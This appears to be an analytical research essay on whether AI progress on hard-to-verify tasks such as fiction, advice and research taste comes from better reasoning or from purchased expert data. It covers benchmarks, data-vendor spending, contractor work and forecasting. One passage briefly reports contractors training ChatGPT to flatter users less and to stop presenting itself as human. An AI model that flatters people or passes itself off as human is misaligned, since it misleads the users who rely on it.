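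For professional work, Todd cites Harvey LAB, a benchmark of realistic legal tasks. GPT-5.4 completed none of the tasks in March 2026, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. Todd also notes that the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin called AI's output mostly "garbage" in January 2026, but four months later said that agents were doing in hours or days what had taken finance graduates weeks or months. Financial analysis takes judgement, but Todd says models had previously made too many spreadsheet errors to be useful, so some of the improvement may have come from the checkable part of the job.

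His examples of judgement in research have a similar complication. LMCA, a benchmark from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, contains more than a thousand arguments in philosophy, decision theory and AI safety. Experts and models both score each argument, and the researchers compare the scores. Models have improved steadily since 2023, and Todd calculates that on this trend they would match the experts in the first half of 2028. In another benchmark, a model designs experiments for a goal such as fine-tuning a model for a particular task. A model with better research taste should reach the same result with less computing power. Improvement on this test sped up around the start of 2026.

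Both tests measure what people usually consider a matter of taste, but a company could train models on either kind of task. It could collect experts' scores for arguments, and it could use a program to measure how well the fine-tuned model performs. In the terms used at the start, judging arguments is messy, and designing these experiments is close to verifiable. Progress on both tests is good evidence that AI companies can improve models' judgement where feedback is available. It is weaker evidence that they can improve how models choose research directions that may take years to produce results.

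Gains in mathematics over the same period were much larger. The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, was about 5% in July 2025. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version in September 2026. Todd's examples from law, philosophy and fiction show no comparable gains.

It is harder to say how much faster mathematics has progressed. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* argues that benchmark scores can show which of two models is better but not by how much. A small gain on one test may reflect a bigger change in ability than a large gain on another. A model that completes 16% of legal tasks might be of little use to law firms, or it might transform their work if those tasks are the expensive ones.

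Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* avoids part of this difficulty by comparing each test with its own past trend. It found that progress had sped up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warned that tasks whose results are harder to verify may not have seen the same speed-up. Progress did not accelerate in the same way on WeirdML V2, which asks models to write programs for unusual machine-learning problems. Epoch AI suggests that companies may not have focused their recent reinforcement learning on this kind of test, in which models have no external tools. If so, the speed-up did not extend to all of programming. However, WeirdML V2 had only about a year of earlier data, so a real acceleration could have gone undetected.

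### When writing gets worse

New models sometimes write worse than the ones they replace. Todd mentions a brief drop in creative writing with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, which users complained about a great deal. A chart of the best score so far doesn't show such drops, because the older model's score is still the highest.

At a public Q&A in January 2026, a developer complained that recent GPT-5 models wrote worse than GPT-4.5. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the company had got writing wrong in GPT-5.2. He explained that it had put most of its effort into reasoning, coding and engineering, and that with limited capacity it sometimes neglects one area when it focuses on another.

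If reasoning strongly improved writing, GPT-5.2, with so much more reasoning training, should have written better than GPT-4.5 even without special attention. Altman's account therefore favours the data explanation, but the comparison is flawed because GPT-4.5 was unusually large and GPT-5.2 may have been a smaller model that started out weaker at prose. "Effort" can also mean something other than new human input, such as a better rubric or a few more weeks spent adjusting the model's tone.

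Neglect also differs from the damage that Huan and colleagues saw after fine-tuning on thinking traces. Altman described a choice about where to spend effort, which OpenAI could reverse in the next model. He did not say that training on code had itself made the writing worse.

### What a common factor would prove

Models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on this to combine 39 benchmarks into a single number. In simplified form, it assumes that

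score of model m on benchmark b = σ( αᵦ · (Cₘ − Dᵦ) )

Here σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1, Cₘ is the model's general capability, Dᵦ is the benchmark's difficulty, and αᵦ is how sharply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. Because the formula accounts for difficulty, a model can get an index score without taking every test.

If this formula fits well, one number, C, can roughly predict how a model will do on a benchmark it has not yet been tested on. C could reflect general reasoning, which would support the reasoning account, but it could equally reflect model size, better web text, or the budget of a company that buys more of everything. A rich company might pay for mathematics problems, legal examples and creative writing ratings at the same time, and its models would then improve at all three even if training on one did not help with the others.

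A common factor can appear even when progress in one area comes at the expense of another. Suppose a company releases six models whose mathematics scores rise by 5, 1, 5, 1 and 5 points from each model to the next, while their writing scores rise by 1, 5, 1, 5 and 1. Each release concentrates on one subject and neglects the other. Because both scores still rise with every release, their correlation across the six models is 0.93, and a single factor accounts for about 97% of the variation. The correlation between the changes in the two scores, however, is −1.

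A researcher could get a more useful answer by comparing models of similar general capability released at about the same time, to see whether those with more reasoning training or those with more new human input wrote better stories. But companies don't publish how much of each their models received.

We can also learn little about how well models write stories from an index made mostly of checkable tests. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports an estimate by the evaluation nonprofit METR that Anthropic's progress on the Capabilities Index since October 2025 has been about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Progress on the index could speed up this much even if creative writing improved no faster than before.

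ADeLe, another way of measuring models, scores each ability separately. Level L is what one person in 10^L can do, so one person in a thousand reaches level 3. On these scales, the gaps between models' stronger and weaker abilities widened in 2025.

This fits Gavin Leech's view that models improved mainly at what companies trained them for. But growth in general capability alone could produce the same pattern. Suppose that each unit of general capability adds two levels in mathematics and one in writing. A model that goes from one unit to three will rise from level 2 to level 6 in mathematics and from level 1 to level 3 in writing. The gap triples, even though both gains have the same cause. More uneven profiles therefore show that training helps some tasks more than others, without showing why.

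### METR's results and the "growing chasm"

In November 2026, two groups seemed to reach different conclusions about open-ended work. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) wrote that they see "a growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks. Ten days later, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported METR's finding that models usually match or beat skilled people on its coding and optimisation tasks and are also improving on tasks that are hard to score.

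METR is well known for a chart of the length of tasks AI models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take a person. In April, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) suggested that the chart might soon be obsolete. METR then updated it with much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) describes two of the judgement tasks. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers considered none of them useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

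Kapoor welcomed the more creative evaluations and was not surprised by the results. The results also fit Todd's figures, since he doesn't expect models to match experts at judging such arguments until 2028, and a model can improve quickly while still being well below human level.

A string of failures can even hide steady improvement, as *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* points out. To put rough numbers on this, suppose that the quality of a model's test designs follows a bell curve, and that METR's researchers find a design useful only if it passes a fixed bar. Four successive models have averages that are four, three, two and one standard deviations below the bar:

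| Model | Share of designs that pass | Useful designs expected among 20 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.003% | 0.0006 |
| Second | 0.13% | 0.03 |
| Third | 2.3% | 0.5 |
| Fourth | 16% | 3 |

Each model is better than the last by the same amount, but researchers who read 20 designs from each would most likely find nothing useful until the fourth model. METR's result of zero could therefore come from models that are about to become useful or from models that have made no progress.

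Kapoor and colleagues' own test has a similar limit. They gave AI agents open-ended research to do, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. That is good evidence of a gap, because research papers are much closer to real work than most benchmarks. But showing that the gap is growing requires at least two measurements, and these were their first results. They plan to repeat the test regularly with newer models.

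Whether the gap is growing also depends on whether it is measured in ability or in time. For example, ability on open-ended tasks might always trail ability on verifiable ones by two years, with both doubling every year. If verifiable ability is 8 this year, open-ended ability would be 2. Next year they would be 16 and 4, so the difference would grow from 6 to 12 while the delay stayed at two years. Todd could therefore be right that open-ended work stays a couple of years behind, even if Kapoor and colleagues are also right that the gap keeps widening.

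So METR's findings and the "growing chasm" are compatible. They would conflict only if Kapoor and colleagues meant that open-ended work had stopped improving, and they say they expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly. The more important disagreement is over whether the delay is getting longer. Epoch AI found that the recent speed-up is concentrated in programming and mathematics, which suggests that the delay might be growing. However, progress on Todd's research-taste benchmark sped up at about the same time as AI research itself, and this is some evidence against a growing delay.

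Data from inside AI companies show that models are uneven even within technical work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how coding agents speed up the company's own research and where their performance is still uneven. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without human help. They managed 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of trained models. Programs can test code, so if verifiability alone determined what agents do well, they should have done well on these coding tasks.

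*Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* used transcripts of METR's tasks to test several hypotheses about why agents are so much stronger at some tasks than others, and found little or no support for any of them. Its author attributes this mostly to limits of the data and method, but also became more doubtful that simple, measurable features of a task can explain the pattern.

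Real work also differs from benchmarks in ways other than verifiability. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared internal figures from OpenAI and Google with estimates of METR's task lengths extrapolated from the Capabilities Index. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated lengths were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation implied. These are technical tasks at AI companies, so many probably have checkable parts. Part of the apparent gap between verifiable and open-ended work may therefore be a gap between tidy test problems and ordinary jobs, where the instructions are vague and much of the necessary information is in other people's heads.

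## What AI companies buy from human experts

AI companies say little about their training data, but they buy a lot of human-made material from outside firms, and journalists have found out a fair amount about these purchases. The companies know better than outsiders how well reasoning carries over to new tasks, and if it carried over very well, they might not need to pay thousands of lawyers and screenwriters.

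### Sellers, spending and pay

The best-known sellers are Scale AI, Surge AI, Mercor and Handshake, which recruit professionals as contractors and sell their work to AI companies. *Feeding the machine* (Dzieza and Field, 2025), an investigation for The Verge, gives a rough estimate from investors and industry insiders that total spending on this work was over $10 billion in 2025, mostly by about five companies. OpenAI's research and development costs that year were more than $19 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Loss Rose Eightfold in 2025 as Costs Hit $34 Billion* (2026). If five companies split the $10 billion equally, each would spend about $2 billion, roughly a tenth of OpenAI's research and development costs.

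The known revenues of the big sellers add up to much less than $10 billion. Scale reportedly expected $2 billion in revenue in 2025, some of it from its other businesses. Surge took in more than $1 billion in 2024, and Mercor's 2025 revenue was less than $614 million. Smaller sellers and contractors hired directly by the AI companies may account for the rest, or the estimate may be too high.

Spending has probably risen a good deal since then. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”*, summarises financial documents obtained by The Information. They show that Mercor took in $614 million in the first half of 2026, up 70% on a year earlier, with about 91% coming from companies that build foundation models. The Information's *Handshake, Mercor Revenue Surges on Demand for Human Contractors to Train AI* reports that Handshake's annualised revenue from AI training rose from $550 million in January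 to nearly $1 billion. The research firm Sacra estimates that a smaller rival, Micro1, reached $1 billion in October, up from $125 million at the end of 2025. Some of this growth may come from customers changing suppliers. When Meta bought 49% of Scale in June 2025, Meta's AI rivals left Scale and demand at Handshake tripled overnight.

Pay varies widely. In October 2026, recruiters were offering lawyers up to $400 an hour, condensed matter physicists $170 and software engineers up to $120, according to Bloomberg figures in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, said in Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* that his company pays some of the best poets $150 an hour. At the low end, about 5,000 people were tagging Instagram videos for $21 an hour when Mercor ended the project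 and offered them the same work at $16.

### One job from request to review

For *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers*, Dzieza (2026) interviewed more than 30 of these workers. One of them, whom he calls Katya, had worked in content marketing until AI automated much of it. An AI interviewer questioned her about her résumé. Mercor then offered her a job if she passed a background check and installed monitoring software. She joined hundreds of people working for an AI company whose name they did not know.

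The experts begin by writing a request that someone might realistically make of a chatbot. On many projects, it has to be a "stumper", which the current model gets wrong. Stumpers are hard to find because a model may solve advanced physics problems and yet recommend changing trains between lines that don't connect.

Next, the worker writes the ideal answer. On some projects, the worker must also write out every step that led to it, in the voice of a chatbot thinking to itself. This gives the model a thinking trace to learn from.

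The worker then lists the criteria that make the answer good. In an example Dzieza and Field take from OpenAI's medical test, an answer about an unresponsive neighbour earns credit for saying to check for a pulse, find a defibrillator and perform CPR, and for meeting 16 other criteria. People who write these rubrics told them that refining a single one often takes 10 hours or more.

Other workers review the material or use the rubrics to grade a model's answers. When there is enough for a batch, the seller delivers it and pauses the job while the AI company checks how the data affects its model. The company may then ask for more, change the instructions or stop buying. Katya's project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor said it had been cancelled.

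More elaborate projects simulate a whole workplace. A team of consultants or lawyers gets email accounts, calendars and a chat app, and writes a hundred or more documents for an invented scenario, such as a mining company considering a move into data centres. A second team uses the documents to devise requests that a model working in this setting fails to handle, then writes ideal answers and rubrics for them.

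Some of this material is partly AI-generated without the buyers' knowledge. One retail expert had to invent requests for inventory dashboards that a model could not build. As her target time fell from eight hours per task to three and a half, she began asking ChatGPT and Copilot for ideas and using another chatbot to make the results sound human. Data companies forbid this and say they constantly have to screen for it.

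### Prose, example answers and judgements

In most of the reported work, experts write example answers or make judgements. Companies seem to buy original, standalone writing less often, though one television writer told Dzieza that a major AI company had hired him to write an entire science-fiction screenplay.

| Kind of material | Reported examples |
|---|---|
| Prose | A full screenplay |
| Example answers | Ideal answers, and accounts of the reasoning behind them |
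| Judgements | Rubrics, grades for rubrics, and ratings of chatbot replies |
| Material for practice | Requests that defeat the model, simulated workplaces, and copies of websites |

Companies also collect judgements on real conversations. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, found that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read people's ChatGPT conversations. For each conversation, a contractor summarises what the person seems to want, then rates and criticises several replies. The instructions call for replies that show an understanding of the user's intent and are helpful, accurate, clear and "appropriately warm". OpenAI tries to remove personal details first but acknowledges that some get through. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models.

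These conversations contain real requests, which contractors can only imitate. Someone paid to invent a request for career advice may make it tidier than one from a person who is bored at work. Because users write their requests without pay, the cost of the ratings understates how much human material goes into this training.

AI companies also buy copies of websites to train models on. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Kourabi and Patel (2026) counted more than 35 companies selling training environments. A copy of a site such as Uber Eats costs about $20,000, and OpenAI had bought hundreds. Three hundred would cost only $6 million, and the company can reuse them for later models. A program can often check whether the model ordered the right meal, so much of this training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). Spending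 on it is therefore poor evidence that human data drives progress on tasks that cannot be checked automatically.

AI companies' purchases have shifted towards rubrics and environments. Companies order tens to hundreds of thousands of rubrics for a single training run, people in the industry told Dzieza and Field. If each rubric takes 10 hours at an assumed $100 an hour, the experts' pay for 100,000 rubrics comes to $100 million. Mercor pays contractors about two-thirds of its revenue, and at that ratio the AI company would pay about $150 million. Demand in China has also shifted from labelling to tasks, environments and verifiers, according to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026). Records of how people use software sell there for 1,000 to 3,000 yuan each (about $150 to $440), and a full record of someone doing a piece of work can sell for around 10,000 yuan.

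But AI companies still buy the older types too. Surge's founder, Edwin Chen, told Dzieza and Field that demand for every type keeps rising and that the types almost complement one another. Project Lily, which relies on ratings, was running in 2026.

According to Kourabi and Patel, people still wrote most rubrics in January 2026, although some firms were trying to have models write them. Model-written rubrics worked quite well in the small experiments described earlier. Either human-written rubrics were worth the extra money for the strongest models, or the companies had not yet found a cheaper method they trusted.

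### Patel's argument from the spending

Dwarkesh Patel argued in December 2025 that these purchases are a sign of how badly models generalise. People don't practise using every program they might need before starting a job, but AI companies pay for environments that teach a model to use a browser or build a financial model in Excel. In his view, teaching models these skills in advance is pointless if they will soon learn on the job, and if they won't, artificial general intelligence is not close.

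Some people told Patel that companies need this clumsy training only to build an automated AI researcher, which will then work out how to make models learn as people do. Patel found it very implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve that problem. He also pointed out that an AI researcher does not need a consultant's PowerPoint skills. Companies that teach models to make slides must therefore expect their models to keep generalising poorly.

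Daniel Kang, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, made a similar point to Dzieza and Field. He said that if the companies were right about where AI is heading, their need for human data should fall as performance rises, but they are spending more than ever on it.

The spending is decent evidence that models need more examples than people do to learn a new job, but much weaker evidence that reasoning contributes little to open-ended work. A model might need a thousand examples where a trainee needs five and still get most of its skill from reasoning. The slides are also weak evidence, because a company can try to automate AI research while selling a product to consultants.

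### Why companies might buy data anyway

A company will buy data whenever the improvement is worth more than the price, even if better reasoning accounts for most of the model's progress. Suppose better reasoning has raised a model's legal memos from 40 to 70 points, and a $20 million dataset would raise them to 75. If those five points would bring in $50 million of extra profit, the company should buy the dataset, although reasoning has contributed six times as much. Foody makes a similar argument for paying poets so well, saying that they teach the model a skill once and it then applies that skill for billions of users. The arithmetic is sound, though he has an obvious interest in making the argument.

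Patel considered this reply and accepted it for common tools such as browsers. He thinks it fails for most jobs because they depend on skills specific to one company or even one day. His example is a biologist who looks at slides and decides whether a dot is a macrophage, a type of immune cell. A developer could train a model to do that, but would have to train it again for a laboratory that prepares its slides differently, and again for the next small task. This is a good argument that bought data won't automate whole jobs, but reasoning might still improve the parts a model can already do.

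Better reasoning may even increase the demand for data. If a model that reasons well learns more from each example, as Toner guessed, each example is worth more to buyers, and spending could rise with performance. She expected hundreds or thousands of examples per area, and an order of 100,000 rubrics spread over a hundred areas would come to 1,000 each. The reported orders therefore fit her guess about as well as they fit Patel's view.

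People need expensive training too. Mowshowitz's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*, a reply to an earlier essay of Patel's, gives the example of an American doctor, who needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency. Nobody concludes from this that doctors can't generalise. The comparison is imperfect, because a new doctor can handle many situations that never came up in training. Mowshowitz quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who thinks models do learn less from each experience than people do and are worse at judging their own work, but considers these differences of degree and says models are improving at both.

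Much of the purchased material may also be information about what customers want, which models could not work out by reasoning alone. The documents that Cox saw show contractors teaching ChatGPT to flatter people less and to stop presenting itself as human. These are decisions about the product, so spending on this training is little evidence of how well the model generalises.

Stumpers, the requests a model gets wrong, are harder to explain this way. A company that wants rubrics only for these is often buying an ability its model lacks. Sending a traveller to the wrong train line, for example, is an error rather than a difference of taste. A linguist who wrote rubrics for a year told Dzieza that late in 2025 the model became much harder to stump, even with obscure theories and Indigenous languages. His output fell from three or four rubrics a week to one at best, and the project ended. The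 rubrics may have taught the model linguistics, but it may also have become better at searching, since it kept finding the right papers.

Finally, one can expect broad progress even if models generalise poorly. A company can look for valuable skills its model lacks, buy data for them, add the data to the next training run and repeat the process. How far this goes depends on the cost of each new skill. In a hypothetical economy with 800 fields of work, where the first costs $100 million to cover, the total is $80 billion if every field costs the same. If each field costs 1% less than the one before, because the model can reuse some of what it has learned, the total is about $10 billion. Patel's macrophage example is still a problem for this approach, because real jobs don't consist of a fixed list of skills.

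### What spending figures cannot show

Sellers' revenue is a poor measure of how much material AI companies buy. If a company spends twice as much but hires lawyers at $400 an hour instead of general raters at $30, it gets less than a sixth as many hours. Some purchases are tests used only to measure a model, never to train it. Revenue is also likely to become a weaker guide to spending by the leading AI companies, since Mercor expects to earn more from AI start-ups and large ordinary businesses than from model builders by 2028.

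The figures also don't show how much money goes to non-verifiable tasks. Sellers told Dzieza and Field that software engineering was the largest field, followed by finance and consulting, and that buyers most want work that is both valuable and fairly easy to verify. Law was popular but harder to check. Kourabi and Patel report more spending on photography, music and design, but don't say how much. Even a breakdown by field would not show the amount spent on non-verifiable tasks, because a field such as finance includes both checkable and uncheckable work.

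It is also unclear how much models would have improved without the purchases. According to Kourabi and Patel, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, so 18 months of gains came from training after pretraining, not from a larger base model. But OpenAI was scaling up reinforcement learning and buying large amounts of data over the same period, so these gains don't show whether better reasoning or more human data mattered more.

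AI companies can measure the gain per dollar by training a model with and without a batch of data. Chinese developers have begun to run such tests and have blacklisted suppliers whose data was a mess, according to 硅星人Pro. Each test measures only what one more batch adds to a model already trained on all the earlier ones. A small gain could mean that human data matters little, or that the company has already bought most of what it needs.

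## What each explanation implies for forecasts

Forecasters usually extend a past trend. For stories and advice, the two explanations lead to different forecasts from the same trend, because one attributes it to better reasoning and the other to more human data, and these inputs may not keep growing at the same rate.

### One past and several futures

Take an invented company whose models gained 20 points on a test of short stories in two years. Over that time, the company doubled the human input behind each new model four times. Its models also became better at reasoning. One available proxy for that is METR's time horizon, the length of task (in skilled-human time) that a model completes half the time. Kinniment and colleagues found that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months, or 6.7 times in two years. A forecaster could credit the whole gain to either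 input:

data account: 20 / 4 = 5 points per doubling of human input

reasoning account: 20 / 6.7 = 3 points per doubling of the time horizon

Stories might also need both, so that the scarcer input sets the pace. In this mixed case, which is an extreme form of the interaction in the earlier equation, the gain is the smaller of the two amounts. The forecasts for the next two years are then:

| What happens next | Data account | Reasoning account | Scarcer input sets the pace |
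|---|---|---|---|
| Both inputs grow as before | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Human input doubles only twice | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Human input stops growing | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| Time horizons double half as fast | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Human input doubles six times | 30 | 20 | 20 |

If human input kept growing at its old pace, a company that spends $2 billion a year on human data, roughly the 2025 average for the biggest buyers, would be spending $32 billion a year after four more doublings. If human input grew by only 70% a year, as Mercor's revenue recently did, it would double about one and a half times in two years, and the data account's forecast would fall to about 8 points. If experts also became scarcer and charged more, the same money would buy less of their time, and the forecast would be lower still.

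### How good a proxy the time horizon is

The time horizon measures reasoning on the kind of tasks where reasoning training works best. Understanding AI points out that METR's tasks are well defined, self-contained and easy to verify, unlike much of what people do at work. The 3 points per doubling in the example is therefore an assumption about how ability on these tasks relates to ability on tasks that cannot be checked automatically, and it could stop holding.

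Doublings of the time horizon also vary in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were almost as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Extending the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This mostly distorts the older part of the trend, since the best models had reached about an hour by March 2025.

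The growth rate seems fairly solid. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time always changed by less than 10%. A 10% error would change the 20-point forecast by about 2 points. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but if they were all off by the same factor, the growth rate would not change. The growth rate could be biased if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, but this possibility is untested.

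A forecast based on reasoning also depends on computing power, which is scarce. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* estimates that the efficiency of pretraining methods doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but would have doubled about every 13 months if runs had stayed at a fixed, fairly small size. The essay calls it fairly likely that RLVR depends on scale in the same way, though there is no conclusive evidence. If companies could no longer expand their data centres, the fourth row of the table might be the right one even with plenty of experts for hire.

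### When human text runs short

Forethought thinks a shortage of high-quality web text already somewhat reduces the gains from larger pretraining runs, and that progress in 2025 was slower than it would have been with more such text. New techniques such as reinforcement learning kept the overall pace up.

It is hard to put a date on running out, because developers can repeat text, accept worse text or have models rewrite what they have. Some simple arithmetic shows how much such measures help:

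years left = ln(usable text / text used today) / ln(yearly growth in use)

Suppose there is ten times as much usable text as the largest training run now uses, and each year's largest run uses 2.5 times as much as the year before's. The text then lasts 2.5 years. If models rephrase all of it into a second, equally useful version, it lasts 3.3 years. Doubling the supply adds only nine months because use grows so quickly.

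Synthetic mathematics and code can postpone the shortage for longer, since a verifier can check as many new problems as a company can afford to generate. Synthetic data does little for career advice, because rewording what people have written adds no new information about how career decisions turn out. If the data explanation is right, a company would still need people to provide that information, though the experiments described earlier suggest it might not need many.

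### Better data than any expert can write

Forethought also considers the objection that progress will stall once models surpass the people they learn from. Companies have improved their data largely by extracting skill that people already had. OpenAI, for example, reportedly paid former investment bankers to build financial models as demonstrations. Once a language model builds better financial models than any banker, these demonstrations are of little use to it. According to the objection, data quality then stops improving.

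Forethought replies that it is easier to set a hard problem and check the answer than to solve it, so people can already build training environments in which models learn to outperform them. A model can also think about a task for a long time and then train on the result. The next version produces work of that quality faster, and can improve on it by again thinking for longer.

Making better data from scratch is still harder than collecting it from experts, so Forethought expects progress to slow when models pass human level. But it expects the slowdown to be about the same proportion at every later stage. Suppose three successive stages would have taken 12, 8 and 5.3 months. If each takes 50% longer, they take 18, 12 and 8 months, so each stage is still a third shorter than the one before.

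A second slowdown comes from new research methods. Models learned today's methods from millions of human-written posts, tutorials and pieces of code, and nothing comparable will exist for a method that an AI has just invented. A model that learns slowly from examples won't learn the new method well from a few write-ups, so companies would have to generate many varied examples.

Forethought expects both slowdowns to be fairly minor and would be surprised if they more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion, a period in which AI rapidly improves AI software without needing many more chips. It also notes that data in many areas has already been approaching the level of top experts. If progress in those areas has not slowed, the effect is probably small.

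The reply is convincing for tasks with a verifier but less so for writing. A model that thinks for longer about a story still needs a way to tell whether the new version is better, and AI judges have preferred models' paper sections to good human originals. Toner argues that AlphaZero, which learned Go by playing against itself, could far surpass the best human players because the rules always determined who had won, whereas learning to predict human text pulls a model towards human-level performance.

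However, the limit applies to example answers more than to judgements. A reader can prefer one novel to another without being able to write either. People could therefore rate the work of a model that writes better than they do, and keep improving it that way. This is harder when it takes years to recognise a better answer, as with choosing a research direction.

Forethought is also much less confident about the period before AI can do AI research by itself, which data bottlenecks might prolong significantly if reinforcement learning keeps generalising poorly. A forecaster who uses Forethought's estimate of the slowdown therefore still has to choose between the two explanations.

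### Forecasters who see non-verifiable tasks as the main uncertainty

In February 2026, Dario Amodei told Patel, in *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, that he was 90% confident that there would be a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He expected models to handle software engineering from start to finish in one or two years. He said his "one little bit of fundamental uncertainty" was about tasks that aren't verifiable, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a discovery like the gene-editing technique CRISPR, or writing a novel. He seemed to give this problem a probability of about 5%, with another 5% for disruptions such as an invasion of Taiwan. He thought that if he was wrong, models would do all the verifiable tasks and many of the others, but not all of them.

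Amodei's forecast and the data account could both be right, because companies might get models to write good novels by buying a great deal of human input. So that 5% is not his probability for the data account.

Amodei also gave a reason to expect more transfer in future. GPT-1, an early OpenAI model, was trained on a narrow collection of literary text and predicted other kinds of text poorly. Models began to generalise with GPT-2, which was trained on a broad sample of the web. He thinks reinforcement learning is following the same path, from mathematics contests to code and then to many other tasks. If so, the transfer that Yin and colleagues measured after training on mathematics alone understates what broader training will achieve. But broader training also leaves fewer tasks out of the training set, so outsiders will find it harder to tell transfer from direct practice.

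Toner thought rapid progress would require either automatic grading to work in new areas or gains to carry over from areas where it already works. An MIT Technology Review article, summarised by Newsroom America, called whether gains carry over the central question about METR's results.

Todd is more optimistic and thinks four more years of existing trends would probably produce AI that is superhuman at many hard-to-verify tasks. It could happen much sooner if someone found a more efficient learning algorithm. He argues that the search for one is probably verifiable work and could succeed in as little as a year. Such an algorithm would undermine forecasts based on the data account, even if that account is right about the past, because a model that learns a job from a handful of examples needs very little human input.

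### What past forecasting errors show

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records on geopolitical questions, did worst. AI experts also expected slower progress than occurred. Leaders of AI companies were a little too optimistic. What they expected within six months tended to take between six and 18 months.

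| Forecast | Outcome | Checkable test? |
|---|---|---|
| Todd: 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 | Yes |
| Todd: 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 | Yes |
| Most forecasters: a 3-hour METR horizon at 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 | Yes |
| Most forecasters: AI assists with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025 | 5.7% | Not a test |
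| Superforecasters: OpenAI and Anthropic earn $90 billion a year by the end of 2026 | $100 billion a year by July 2026 | Not a test |

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate was that AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

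Todd doesn't score open-ended tasks separately, and the clearest misses in his scoring are on checkable ones. Revenue and use at work reflect both kinds. His scoring is strong evidence that people underestimated reasoning, but little evidence about whether they also underestimated how well models would write or give advice. Someone who doubles every forecast because past ones were too low is assuming that the errors on checkable tasks carry over to open-ended ones, which is close to assuming that better reasoning drives progress on both.

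His explanation of his own errors has the same limit. In early 2025, he could not tell whether the faster progress of 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. Progress stayed on the faster trend. Nobody has an equally clear trend for research judgement or fiction, so forecasts about them cannot be corrected in the same way.

Forecasts over shorter periods have done better. Epoch AI found that the median forecast for the FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual score was 40.7%. Forecasters underestimated scores by about 13 points on OSWorld, a test of using a computer, and 20 points on Cybench, a cybersecurity test.

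Forecasters can also overcorrect. In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. When Claude Opus 4.6 reached roughly 12 hours within weeks, she wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) that this forecast already felt much too conservative. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours, close to her original forecast. METR had switched to new and harder tasks by then, so this result doesn't settle whether that forecast was right.

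Whether a forecast looks accurate also depends on what one compares it with. Todd reports that events have moved 70–90% as fast as in *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress. But Naam calculates that the scenario's task lengths are more than 100 times those OpenAI and Google measured in their own work. Forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. The lack of large effects would make sense if models lag at the open-ended parts of jobs, but companies are also slow to adopt any new technology.

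### Which jobs change first

If human data drives progress, AI will affect jobs in roughly the order that companies buy data for them. Software engineering, finance and consulting will come first, because companies have bought the most data for them so far. Work with few experts or little money behind it will come late, even if it is not especially difficult. An adviser on the pension rules of a small country might be unaffected for years only because no AI company has hired anyone to write examples.

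If better reasoning drives progress, that adviser has less protection, because the rules are public and a model that reasons well could read them and work through a client's case. The last jobs to change would instead be those that depend on information nobody has written down or on being physically present.

Both explanations predict early progress in law, since legal work involves a lot of reasoning and AI companies buy a lot of legal data. Spending on AI for legal work roughly tripled in 2026, according to Todd, but this is weak evidence for choosing between the two explanations. Progress in small, neglected fields is better evidence.

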